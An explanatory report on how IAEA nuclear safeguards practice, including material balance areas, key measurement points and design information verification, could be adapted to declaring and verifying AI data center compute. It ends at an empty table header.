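# Data centers as accounting units: material balance areas and design verification applied to AI compute

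## Nuclear safeguards and AI data centers: the basics

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their commitments on nuclear material and facilities. A state declares what it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration on site. Like nuclear programs, advanced AI depends on large, fixed and expensive sites, in this case the data centers whose chips train and run the models. The question is whether a state could declare a data center as it declares a nuclear plant, and whether outsiders could check the declaration. No international regime of this kind exists for AI, so any answer has to draw on the nuclear record, published proposals and what engineers know about data centers.

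### What a state undertakes, and who checks it

The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, lets the agency set up and run safeguards. States' duty to accept them comes mostly from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Every party to the NPT except the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's Board of Governors approved the template for these agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, in 1971.

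A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts safeguards on all source material and special fissionable material (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere (IAEA, 2022). This includes material the state has failed to declare, but for a long time the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. Then inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements, and in 1993 the agency began a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The program led to the additional protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and access.

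Safeguards coverage is now close to universal. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, of which 144 also had an additional protocol. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which they list some facilities and the IAEA chooses among them. This exception matters for AI because the United States, one of the five, has most of the largest known AI data centers.

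The procedures in a comprehensive safeguards agreement do not apply to uranium still in mining or ore processing, and a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of nuclear material. Ninety-nine states with very little nuclear material have protocols that suspend many of the usual procedures. Any scheme for computing would also need a minimum threshold, since some AI chips are in university basements and small offices.

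Checking begins with the plant operator, who divides the plant into material balance areas (zones where material coming in, going out and remaining can be tallied), measures the transfers between them and periodically takes a physical inventory. The difference between the inventory and the books is called "material unaccounted for". The operator also keeps operating records, which for a reactor include the heat produced over a period. An accountant can use that figure to work out how much plutonium has formed in the fuel.

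The state's nuclear authority then prepares reports for the IAEA from these records, makes sure operators follow the accounting procedures and arranges access for inspectors. The IAEA compares the reports with the plant's records, verifies the material independently and tests whether measurement error can explain any discrepancy. It sends the state a statement of what it did and concluded.

Inspectors look for diversion and misuse, among other things. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives or for unknown purposes. Misuse is the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared site. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium and then removes them.

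By analogy, diversion of compute might mean removing AI chips from a declared hall without explanation, and misuse might mean running an unreported job in a declared hall. The IAEA also looks for nuclear sites that a state never declared, and the counterpart would be a secret data center. The analogy is loose in one important way, because someone can later find and weigh plutonium made in secret, while a secret training run leaves behind a file that its owner can copy or move in minutes. The chips used for the run look the same as before.

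Safeguards are costly and involve more than record-keeping. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to a video shown at its safeguards symposium in November 2026 and reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Even so, the IAEA promises only "credible" assurance, not absolute, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter violations.

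Operators get some protection in return. The IAEA's older safeguards rules of 1965–68, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), forbid agency staff to disclose commercial and industrial secrets to outsiders. Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff. AI companies would presumably ask for at least as much protection, given how valuable their model files are.

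### Inside an AI data center

The smallest part of interest is the AI chip, a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. A server is a computer that holds several of these chips (often eight), along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Servers slide into a rack, a steel cabinet somewhat taller than a person. In some recent designs, the rack is almost a single machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, connects 72 GPUs with very fast links.

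Racks stand in rows in a data hall, a room with its own power and cooling supply. A building holds one or more halls. Several buildings on one site make a campus, usually with shared power and network connections. The next level up, the cloud region, is a commercial unit. It is a named group of data centers in one geographic area that a provider sells to customers as one location. A customer who rents chips in a region may not know which building the chips are in.

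People do not agree on where one data center stops and the next begins. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts a group of nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km, and it does not require a network between the buildings. This definition is sensible for a census but would leave much open to dispute in a declaration.

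Every unit needs electricity, cooling and network links. Power comes from the grid or from generators on or near the site, and passes through transformers and distribution gear to the racks, often with batteries to cover interruptions. The power supply limits how many chips can run at once. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat. Air or liquid carries it away from the chips, and chillers, fans or cooling towers outside the hall release it. If the cooling fails, the chips must slow down or stop within minutes.

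The interconnect is the set of network links that let chips work together on one task. Links inside a rack are the fastest. Slower ones join the racks in a building, and optical fiber joins buildings and sites. A warehouse full of chips with poor links between them can run many small jobs but is poorly suited to one very large job.

Training and serving a model use a data center differently. Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, step by step, to improve its output. A large run splits that work across thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so a slow interconnect slows all of them down. Serving a model means running the finished model for its users. One copy often fits on a server or a rack, the copies rarely need to communicate, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity.

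The same chips can train AI models and serve them to users, and an operator can switch between the two with software alone. The patterns of the two workloads also overlap, because much recent training has the model generate large amounts of text, which resembles serving, and then learn from graded results. An outsider therefore can't tell what a hall is used for just from knowing exactly what equipment it contains.

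### How big a campus is in late 2026

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch puts its IT power (the electricity for computing hardware, excluding cooling) at 1,246 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch puts the data center's computing capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The unit makes it possible to add up chips of different makes, but it measures the hardware's maximum performance, not how much of that capacity is in use.

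Epoch's researchers estimate these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and often infer IT power from the cooling equipment they can see. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is about 890 to 1,740 MW. Outsiders can therefore already check a declared figure roughly without the operator's help. They would catch an operator who declared a third of the real capacity, but would probably miss one who left out a tenth.

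Finding every site is harder. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Even an honest power figure needs a careful definition, because it can cover different sets of equipment. In a securities filing, the operator described its first cluster at the site as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers alone, and puts the IT power at that stage at 239 MW. Multiplying that by 1.4, Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other overhead at sites outside the biggest cloud companies, gives a total of about 335 MW.

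The word "processor" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs and a conventional processor. Epoch credits the first cluster with 278,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.5 H100-equivalents per "processor", and each one draws 1.9 kilowatts. Both figures fit one GPU, not two. If the operator had meant modules, the cluster would have held twice as many GPUs, so an inspector would want to settle the definition before counting anything.

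The site has grown much faster than nuclear facilities do. Workers began clearing land next to the existing building in February 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October of that year. By June 2026 the site had about four times as much computing capacity. Epoch's ranking of 6 November 2026 listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. The database figure of 1,246 MW is 300 MW higher, either because new equipment came online or because Epoch revised its estimate. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

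Nuclear inspectors prefer to be involved long before a plant opens. Madden (2026), writing in *Viewpoint* as an IAEA safeguards evaluator, advises designers to plan for safeguards as early as possible because retrofitting is costly. At the Colossus 2 data center, where the operator already had a building, about eight months passed between the first land clearing and the first working cluster. That leaves little time to plan safeguards, and a declaration that was accurate in spring could be badly out of date by autumn.

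### What a declaration could be for

The IAEA's accounts help verify states' promise not to use nuclear material in explosives. A declaration of computing capacity would also need to help verify compliance with some rule, and what it had to contain would depend on that rule.

One candidate is a training threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Capacity, time and utilization together determine how many operations a site can perform. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that governments set the threshold at 10²⁷ operations. By Epoch AI's figures, 1,112,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8-bit precision, a low-precision number format. Scaled up to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 2.9 × 10²¹. If a training run achieves a third of the peak, then:

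10²⁷ ÷ (2.9 × 10²¹ × 1/3) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

A tenth of the campus would need about four months for the same run. Inspectors can therefore use declared capacity to calculate the most a site could have trained in a given period, but not to tell whether it trained anything. The operator of a campus this size could cross the threshold in two weeks and spend the rest of the year serving customers. To enforce a threshold, inspectors would need some evidence about the workload (the job the chips were running).

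A notification duty would require less. The operator, or the state on its behalf, would report each new site, expansion or planned large training run, and inspectors would check that the reports were accurate and that none were missing. Much of the evidence for new sites and expansions is physical, such as buildings, substations, cooling equipment and chip deliveries, but a planned training run leaves little such evidence before it starts.

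A cap would limit how much computing capacity a company or state may have, or how much may be in one place. Checking a cap comes closest to nuclear stocktaking, because an inspector could in principle count equipment and compare the count with the records. It also requires the most complete declarations, because if capacity were hidden at one site, exact counts at all the others could not show that the cap had been met.

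## How the IAEA divides nuclear facilities into material balance areas

Inspectors need a precise boundary to account for what a site holds. In nuclear safeguards, that boundary encloses a material balance area (MBA), and it need not follow a fence or wall. A reactor may be one MBA and a fuel factory three, while many small laboratories across a country may share one.

The IAEA also reaches a technical conclusion from verification for each material balance area. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template agreement (*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required*, 1972), this conclusion gives the amount of material unaccounted for over a specific period and the limits of accuracy of that amount. Comparing this system with its rules from the 1960s, the IAEA notes that the earlier rules do not specify a conclusion of this kind.

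### Areas, measurement points and strategic points

Paragraph 110 of INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA quotes in its safeguards glossary, defines a material balance area (MBA) as "an area in or outside of a facility" where it is possible to determine both the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out and, "when necessary, in accordance with specified procedures", the physical inventory inside. These conditions let the agency draw up a material balance.

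"Facility" is a legal term that covers reactors, critical assemblies (small experimental reactors), separate stores, and plants for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. It also covers any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, which is equivalent to 1 kg of plutonium or 10 metric tons of natural uranium. A material balance area can also lie outside a facility, so the accounts include smaller users too.

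Every transfer into or out of the area must be measurable. If even one route out goes unmeasured, missing material could have left that way, and the balance proves little. The operator needs to be able to establish the physical inventory only when required, usually once a year, and relies on the accounting records between those dates.

Under paragraph 108, a key measurement point (KMP) is a place where nuclear material is in a form that can be measured to determine its flow or inventory. Material in a drum on a scale or in a fuel assembly with a legible serial number meets this condition, but powder stuck to the inside of a furnace does not. KMPs include, but are not limited to, inputs, outputs (including measured waste) and stores.

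The difference between flow and inventory points is easiest to see in the balance itself:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for. PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The book inventory is PB + X − Y. Inventory KMPs, such as storage rooms, supply PB and PE. Flow KMPs on the boundary supply the transfers in X and Y. A flow KMP can also lie inside the area, where it tracks material moving between stores without affecting the total. X and Y can also include changes other than transfers. For example, a reactor produces plutonium and consumes uranium, and its accountants record these changes as nuclear production and nuclear loss.

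Strategic points are a broader category than KMPs. Paragraph 116 defines them as locations the agency selects when it examines a facility's design. Together, all the strategic points must yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. They can include KMPs and places where inspectors use containment (walls, lids and the seals on them) or surveillance (mostly cameras). A hatch monitored by a camera can therefore be a strategic point even if nobody measures anything there.

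INFCIRC/153, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, limits routine inspections to the agreed strategic points and the facility's records. Before those points are in place, inspectors may go wherever the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. Afterward, if the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek access to other locations through a special inspection, after consulting the state. If the agency leaves a room out of the strategic points at the start, it may therefore find it hard to get in later.

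### Who draws the boundary

The operator draws the initial boundaries, and the state describes them to the IAEA in the facility's design information, which it submits on a standard questionnaire. According to the James Martin Center reprint, this information must also include the plant's purpose, nominal capacity and location, the form and flow of its nuclear material, the layout of important equipment, and the methods for measuring flows and taking inventory.

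The IAEA uses this information to determine the areas for its own accounting and to select the KMPs. These choices go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed document that the state and the agency negotiate to carry out the safeguards agreement. The agency can revisit its choices if operating conditions or safeguards technology change.

The operator's boundaries and the agency's do not have to match, though the IAEA's 2014 guide to reactor design notes that verification may be simpler if they do. The guide suggests that the agency draft preliminary definitions of the areas and KMPs at the basic design stage, when the main systems are taking shape but the detailed drawings are not finished. Moving a doorway or adding a weighing station costs less then than after construction.

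Paragraph 46(b) gives a non-exhaustive list of four criteria for drawing the areas. The first is that an area's size should be related to how accurately its balance can be established. The same percentage error can conceal the loss of more kilograms in a large account than in a small one, so this criterion usually favors smaller areas.

The agency should also use containment and surveillance wherever they help to ensure that the flow measurements are complete. If inspectors seal two of a storeroom's three doors and put a camera on the third, they can concentrate their measurements at the third door and be fairly confident that nothing has bypassed the scale. Thick walls with few openings therefore make good boundaries, and INFCIRC/153 mentions containment as a means of defining areas.

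The third criterion lets the agency combine several areas, even at distinct sites, if the result is consistent with its verification requirements. Combining areas reduces measurements and paperwork, because material moving between the old areas no longer crosses a boundary. But the agency's balance no longer shows which part of the combined area a loss came from.

The last criterion protects trade secrets. If the state asks, the agency may establish a special MBA around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors could then measure what enters and leaves the step without studying how it works. The area would still have to meet the ordinary definition of an MBA, so someone would have to determine how much material was inside at stocktaking. An operator might do this by running all the material out of the equipment and measuring it elsewhere. AI companies would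 probably want a similar arrangement for parts of their data centers.

### A light-water reactor

Most nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Their fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods filled with uranium pellets. Because the nuclear material stays inside these assemblies, the IAEA calls such a reactor an item facility, and accounting for the material consists largely of counting and identifying items.

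The simplified layout in the IAEA's reactor guide has three inventory KMPs and four flow KMPs. The inventory points are the fresh fuel store, the reactor core and the spent fuel pond, where used assemblies cool under water. Two of the flow points lie on the facility boundary, one for fresh fuel arriving and one for spent fuel leaving. The other two cover transfers from the store to the core and from the core to the pond.

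An invented year at such a plant shows how the points fit together. All the figures are numbers of fuel assemblies.

| | Fresh fuel store | Core | Spent fuel pond | Whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 20 | 157 | 500 | 677 |
| Arrive from supplier | +50 | | | +50 |
| Move into core | −52 | +52 | | 0 |
| Move to pond | | −52 | +52 | 0 |
| Leave the site | | | −30 | −30 |
| End of year | 18 | 157 | 522 | 697 |

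Only arrivals and departures change the total for the area. An inspector uses the records of internal moves to locate the 697 assemblies. If the inspector finds 696, measurement error can't explain the difference. In an area that contains only items, MUF should be zero, and any other result means that someone has made a mistake or an assembly is missing.

Inspectors check fuel differently in each place. Fresh fuel usually arrives in containers under an IAEA seal. An inspector removes the seal, watches the operator unload the fuel, and identifies and counts the assemblies. In the pond, spent fuel gives off a faint blue glow. Inspectors can observe it from above with a special viewer, which helps them tell fuel from dummy assemblies. When spent fuel leaves, inspectors typically identify and measure the assemblies as the operator loads them into a transport cask, and then seal the cask.

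Inspectors cannot access the core while the reactor runs. Some reactors now run 18 months between refuelings, so a calendar year can pass without the operator opening the core. In that case, according to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors verify everything except the core, which has stayed under seal since the last inventory check. They verify the fuel in the core when the operator next opens it.

The state sends the IAEA three kinds of accounting report for the area:

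- An inventory change report lists material added or removed, batch by batch. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred or was established.
- A material balance report covers the period between two physical inventories. It starts with the opening inventory, adds and subtracts the changes, and ends with MUF. It is due within 30 days of the physical inventory.
- A physical inventory listing accompanies the balance report and identifies every batch found.

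In the invented year, the 50 arrivals and 30 departures would appear in the inventory change reports, but the refueling moves would not, because they do not change what the area contains. The operator tracks those moves in the plant's operating records, which show where each fuel element is. The state must submit a balance report for every area under safeguards, even an empty one. The IAEA sends the state a statement of each area's book inventory every six months.

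The IAEA's reactor guide treats transfers into and out of the core as flow KMPs, while its glossary cites them as something inspectors verify at other strategic points. This difference does not affect the material balance, because the transfers do not cross the area's boundary.

Even when the count of fuel assemblies is exact, the amount of plutonium in them is an estimate. Uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium and other elements while the reactor runs, and according to the IAEA's guide, the new composition is hard to calculate accurately and even harder to measure. Counting whole assemblies is also not enough if a plant can take them apart and replace single rods.

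The material balance also would not reveal misuse of the plant with undeclared uranium targets, because the targets were never recorded and removing them would leave no discrepancy. The agency uses cameras, seals, power monitoring and checks of the plant's design to detect this misuse.

### A fuel fabrication plant

Uranium is harder to account for in a plant that makes reactor fuel, because it goes through the plant in loose form. It often arrives as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that the plant heats into a gas and converts to uranium oxide powder. Workers press the powder into pellets, bake and grind them, load them into rods and assemble the rods into finished fuel. Each step leaves some uranium in scrap, waste or the equipment. Operators call the material stuck in the equipment "hold-up", which the IAEA describes in a 2017 guide to fuel plant design as notoriously difficult to control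 or quantify.

In the guide's example, the plant has three MBAs. The receiving area holds sealed containers of feed material, and the product area holds finished assemblies, so inspectors can treat the contents of both as items. The process area between them holds the loose material. The operator has to measure the uranium there by weight, volume and chemical analysis, and a nonzero MUF is normal.

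The guide's diagram has six KMPs, all described in terms of flows:

1. Feed material arriving at the receiving area, or leaving it if necessary.
2. Transfers from the receiving area to the process area.
3. Transfers from the process area to the product area.
4. Shipments of finished fuel.
5. Any receipts and shipments of high-grade nuclear material.
6. Transfers and shipments of solid waste and analytical samples.

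The plant also needs places to determine its inventory, generally in the storage areas, where material is easiest to measure.

Suppose the process area starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium and receives 100,000 kg from the receiving area. During the year it sends 98,600 kg to the product area and 900 kg out as waste and samples. The books should then show:

10,000 + 100,000 − 98,600 − 900 = 10,500 kg

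If the operator cleans out the equipment, measures everything and finds 10,380 kg, the MUF is 120 kg. Whether that is significant depends on how accurate the measurements were. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.003 for uranium fabrication, expressed as one relative standard deviation (a measure of random spread, as a fraction of the total). For a year's throughput of 100,000 kg, that is 300 kg, so measurement error could easily explain a MUF of 120 kg.

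The separate areas keep other problems out of this figure. If a supplier overstated its deliveries by 80 kg, the shortage could look like a processing loss in a single account with too few measurements. With a receiving area, the operator can detect the shortage on arrival and record it as a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what the sender stated and what the recipient measured. Likewise, a count would reveal a container missing from the receiving area or an assembly missing from the product area, which the 300 kg of uncertainty in the process area could otherwise hide.

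Three areas also require three sets of accounting reports. A transfer from receiving to processing appears twice, once as a shipment and once as a receipt, and the IAEA checks that the entries match. This is useful evidence, but it makes more work for the operator and the state. The IAEA's guide also accepts a single MBA for the whole plant if there are enough KMPs to separate shipper/receiver differences from MUF.

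### Why size matters

The problem of scale is most serious at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.010 for plutonium reprocessing, again as one relative standard deviation. Take an illustrative plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and apply the figure to that throughput:

8,000 kg × 0.010 = 80 kg

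The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The uncertainty is ten times as large. By contrast, 300 kg of uranium at the fuel plant, if enriched to 4%, would contain 12 kg of uranium-235, less than a sixth of the 75 kg significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. A material balance can therefore work tolerably well for one plant and be far too coarse for another.

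The 80 kg is one standard deviation of the expected error, not a detection limit or an alarm threshold, and errors alone often exceed it. Experts set the 0.010 figure in the 1970s from operating experience, and a particular plant may do better or worse. Suppose the agency investigated any apparent loss above 132 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had lost nothing would cross that line in one year out of twenty. A real loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. For a 95% chance, someone would have to remove about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

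Splitting the plant into smaller areas helps if it has parallel production lines. Four lines handling 2,000 kg each would have an uncertainty of 20 kg each, and inspectors could see which line was short. But 20 kg is still two and a half significant quantities.

Splitting helps much less if the areas are successive steps in a single process. The whole 8,000 kg passes through each step, so each area would again have an error of 80 kg at the same percentage uncertainty. Every new boundary also needs a key measurement point (KMP), where the plutonium has to be in a measurable form. The operator does gain better information about where a loss occurred, and can keep poor measurements apart from good ones. For example, the expected uncertainty for separate waste storage is 0.25, so it makes sense to keep waste out of the product account.

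Having more areas also creates a risk that an operator could move material from one to another and have it counted twice if inspectors visit them at different times. The IAEA calls this borrowing and includes simultaneous inspections among its countermeasures.

The other common remedy is to close the balance more often. At a steady rate, the illustrative plant handles about 667 kg a month, and 1% of that is only 6.7 kg. This looks far better than 80 kg, but it leaves out the plutonium inside the equipment, which the operator has to measure at the start and end of every period. Suppose the plant holds 500 kg in its tanks and pipes, and each measurement of it has an independent error of 5 kg. The errors combine as follows:

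√(6.7² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 9.7 kg

With weekly balances, the flow error falls to about 1.5 kg, but the total uncertainty falls only to 7.2 kg. More frequent balances cannot reduce it below about 7 kg unless the plant measures its inventory more accurately.

Frequent balances are most useful for detecting a large removal quickly, which is important with plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal weapon components in one to three weeks, so an annual balance could reveal the removal many months too late.

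Frequent balances are much less effective at detecting slow removal. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 0.7 kg a month, far below the monthly error. Inspectors can add up the monthly results and look for a trend, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. If the flow errors were independent from month to month, they would partly cancel and total about 23 kg over the year. If they all came from the same badly calibrated instrument, they would still total 80 kg. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which operators have to reduce in other ways, for example by checking instruments against known standards.

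At bulk plants with large flows, the IAEA can use near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator continually updates detailed records and shares them with the agency. The records include the uncertainty of every measurement and estimates for equipment whose contents cannot be measured directly. This allows balances between annual inventories without a full shutdown, but it does not improve the underlying measurements. INFCIRC/153 calls accountancy a measure of "fundamental importance" and adds containment and surveillance as important complements. The agency needs both complements at large plutonium plants.

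### One area for many small sites

The rules also have to cover places with very little nuclear material, such as a university laboratory or a company that uses depleted uranium as radiation shielding. The IAEA calls a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less a "location outside facilities". Giving each one its own material balance area and reports would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

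A state can put many locations into one catch-all material balance area (MBA). According to the IAEA's glossary, the individual locations often serve as key measurement points (KMPs) within it. No single wall encloses the area, and its locations may be hundreds of kilometers apart. The state can still account for the material by adding up what the locations hold and recording what enters or leaves the group.

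The state also has to provide less information than it would for a reactor or factory. Under INFCIRC/153, in the version reprinted by the James Martin Center, it must give a general description of how the location uses the material, its address, the user's name and the accounting procedures. If an area outside facilities holds no more than five effective kilograms and handles no more than that in a year, the agency may carry out at most one routine inspection there per year.

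A catch-all area gives a less detailed balance. If one laboratory gives a container to another in the same area, the total stays the same, and only the records for the individual locations show the move. That is reasonable for small quantities, but it would be a poor way to account for a reprocessing plant, where the agency needs to know both how much plutonium is missing and from which part of the process.

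## How the IAEA checks the declared design of a facility

Uranium could bypass every key measurement point through a pipe or basement room that inspectors had never seen. The IAEA therefore checks the plant as well as the material, to see whether the operator built what the state declared and whether anyone has changed it since.

### The questionnaire and the equipment list

The operator first fills in the IAEA's design information questionnaire, and the state's nuclear authority sends it to the agency. The answers describe the plant, its accounting, and the features that affect containment and surveillance. When something relevant changes, the state sends a written addendum.

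*Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes in detail what happens next. It draws on the first-hand experience of participants in a workshop at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center. Many of them had been IAEA inspectors or had helped the agency verify designs.

The IAEA first examines the answers at a desk. The officer responsible for the facility compares them with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and magazine articles, looking for errors, gaps and contradictions. The IAEA sends questions back to the operator through the national authority. This examination can take place far from the plant. For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, inspectors began reviewing drawings in the mid-1990s at the operator's business office in Tokyo. The drawings stayed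 on a computer in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities had sealed.

The agency uses the examination to choose strategic points, draw up an essential equipment list, and write a verification plan, which sets out what inspectors should check on site at each stage of the plant's life.

This list covers the equipment, systems and structures "essential for the declared operation of a facility". An item belongs on the list if it can affect whether the plant is running, what the plant can do or how much nuclear material the plant holds. In a reprocessing plant, the tanks where acid dissolves spent fuel would qualify. A large plant has far too many valves, pipes and doors for inspectors to check them all on every visit, so the list lets them concentrate on the places where a change would matter and gives them a baseline for detecting changes. The list has to be up to date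 to be useful, and the Idaho workshop recommended that the IAEA update its lists.

### The first visit and the later ones

The on-site work is called design information verification (DIV). In the first DIV at a new plant, inspectors confirm that the finished building matches the declaration. They measure the outside and compare it with the drawings. They may also compare the building's footprint with those of similar plants to roughly estimate its capacity.

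Inspectors look for undeclared space inside the facility. They pay special attention to doorways, pipe trenches, basements and upper floors because an operator could use them to extend the process area. They also check the number, size and arrangement of the main equipment, trace the routes that nuclear material will take, and assess whether the planned instruments will be accurate enough for nuclear material accounting.

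Inspectors can do much of this only during construction. Construction at Rokkasho began in 1996. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels, so inspectors examined the excavations before the builders poured the concrete. They planned visits about every three months at first, then every month when workers were installing pipes and vessels.

Inspectors also watched the operator calibrate the process vessels, which means working out what volume of liquid each instrument reading represents. The vessels are hard to reach once radioactive material has entered the plant. The operator recalibrates the instruments every year, but later measurements still depend on the first calibration.

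After a plant opens, the IAEA verifies the design again at least once a year, usually during the annual stocktaking. A modification that changes the plant's nominal capacity, or a move to a new phase such as shutdown, can trigger another visit. Under the IAEA's safeguards manual, which Durst and colleagues quote, planners are to select "a limited number of the objectives" in the verification plan for each repeat visit. Inspectors build up their knowledge of the plant over many visits and may not see every part of it in any one year.

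The visits continue after the plant closes, until the IAEA considers it decommissioned for safeguards purposes. To meet that standard, the operator must have removed the essential equipment or made it unusable.

### How DIV differs from an inspection

An inspection mainly checks nuclear material and the records about it, while a design information verification (DIV) checks buildings and equipment. The IAEA's rights also differ between the two. Routine inspectors must keep to the agreed strategic points and the records, but a DIV has to cover more of the facility because the IAEA uses the design information to choose those points.

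DIV also covers a longer period. The IAEA defines it as "a continuing right" through every phase of a facility's life, so the agency can verify a design before any nuclear material arrives. For example, the Karun power plant in Iran is in the early stages of construction and holds no nuclear material. The IAEA therefore planned no inventory check there in early 2026, although the plant already had a design to verify.

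Inspections and design information verification (DIV) often happen on the same trip, and the IAEA's reports on Iran frequently list them together as "inspections/DIVs". An inspector who has come to check uranium can also notice that a pipe has been moved, and inspectors discovered the best-documented recent design change this way.

### When a state has to report a new plant

Code 3.1, a provision in the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the timing of the first declaration. The original version required design information for a new facility "normally not later than 180 days" before it was due to receive nuclear material. A large reprocessing plant can take ten years to build, so the IAEA might have learned nothing officially until nine and a half years into the project, when the basements would already have been covered in concrete.

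In 1992, the year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on states to report design information much earlier. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state submits preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorize construction, whichever comes first. It then provides fuller information as the project moves through design, construction and commissioning.

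Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. That day it also stopped carrying out its commitments under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. The timing suggests that Iran regarded the code as part of that deal.

The IAEA regards applying modified Code 3.1 as a separate legal duty. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) cites Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, under which the Subsidiary Arrangements can change only if Iran and the IAEA both agree. It adds that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified code.

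In 2023 Iran announced plans for several new reactors, and that November its vice-president spoke of excavation for one of them "in the coming days". If the modified code applies, Iran already owes the IAEA design information for these reactors. If only the original code applies, Iran can wait until about six months before the first fuel arrives. The IAEA has received no early design information for any of them.

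### What the tools can detect

For most design information verifications (DIVs), inspectors have relied on their eyes, the operator's drawings, tape measures and handheld laser distance meters. They also take photographs and compare them with those from earlier visits. These methods work reasonably well for walls and doors, but a process cell (a shielded room full of tanks and pipes) can be too complicated to sketch accurately.

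The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, developed a laser scanner for such rooms. It sweeps an infrared beam around the room and builds a three-dimensional model from the reflections. A scan typically takes less than five minutes and is accurate to about a millimeter. On a later visit, an inspector scans the room again, and software highlights anything that has moved by more than a chosen distance.

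The inspector does not have to put the scanner back in the same spot or even use the same model, according to Jung, Lebrun and colleagues in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*. The team, from the IAEA and the Joint Research Centre, says the method can detect any structural change, even a minor one, but this is true only of surfaces that the beam can reach. One tank can hide another, so a crowded room needs several scans from different positions. The beam cannot penetrate vessels, walls or soil, and nobody can carry the scanner into a room that has become highly radioactive.

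Inspectors had other problems at Rokkasho. Builders worked around the clock, and scaffolding and tarpaulins often blocked the scanner's beam. Combining several scans into one model took a lot of office time, and was very difficult if the inspector had not recorded where the scanner stood. Inspectors then had to compare the model with electrical, mechanical and piping drawings, which many of them had not been trained to read.

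The operator also worried about the detail in the scans, which were almost as sharp as photographs and showed proprietary equipment. The operator and the Japanese authorities made sure that inspectors did not take the hard disk back to Vienna, so the inspectors had to analyze the scans in their office at the plant. Durst and colleagues thought this concern could limit the scanner's use elsewhere.

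Other tools can help with things that a laser scanner misses:

| Tool | What it can reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
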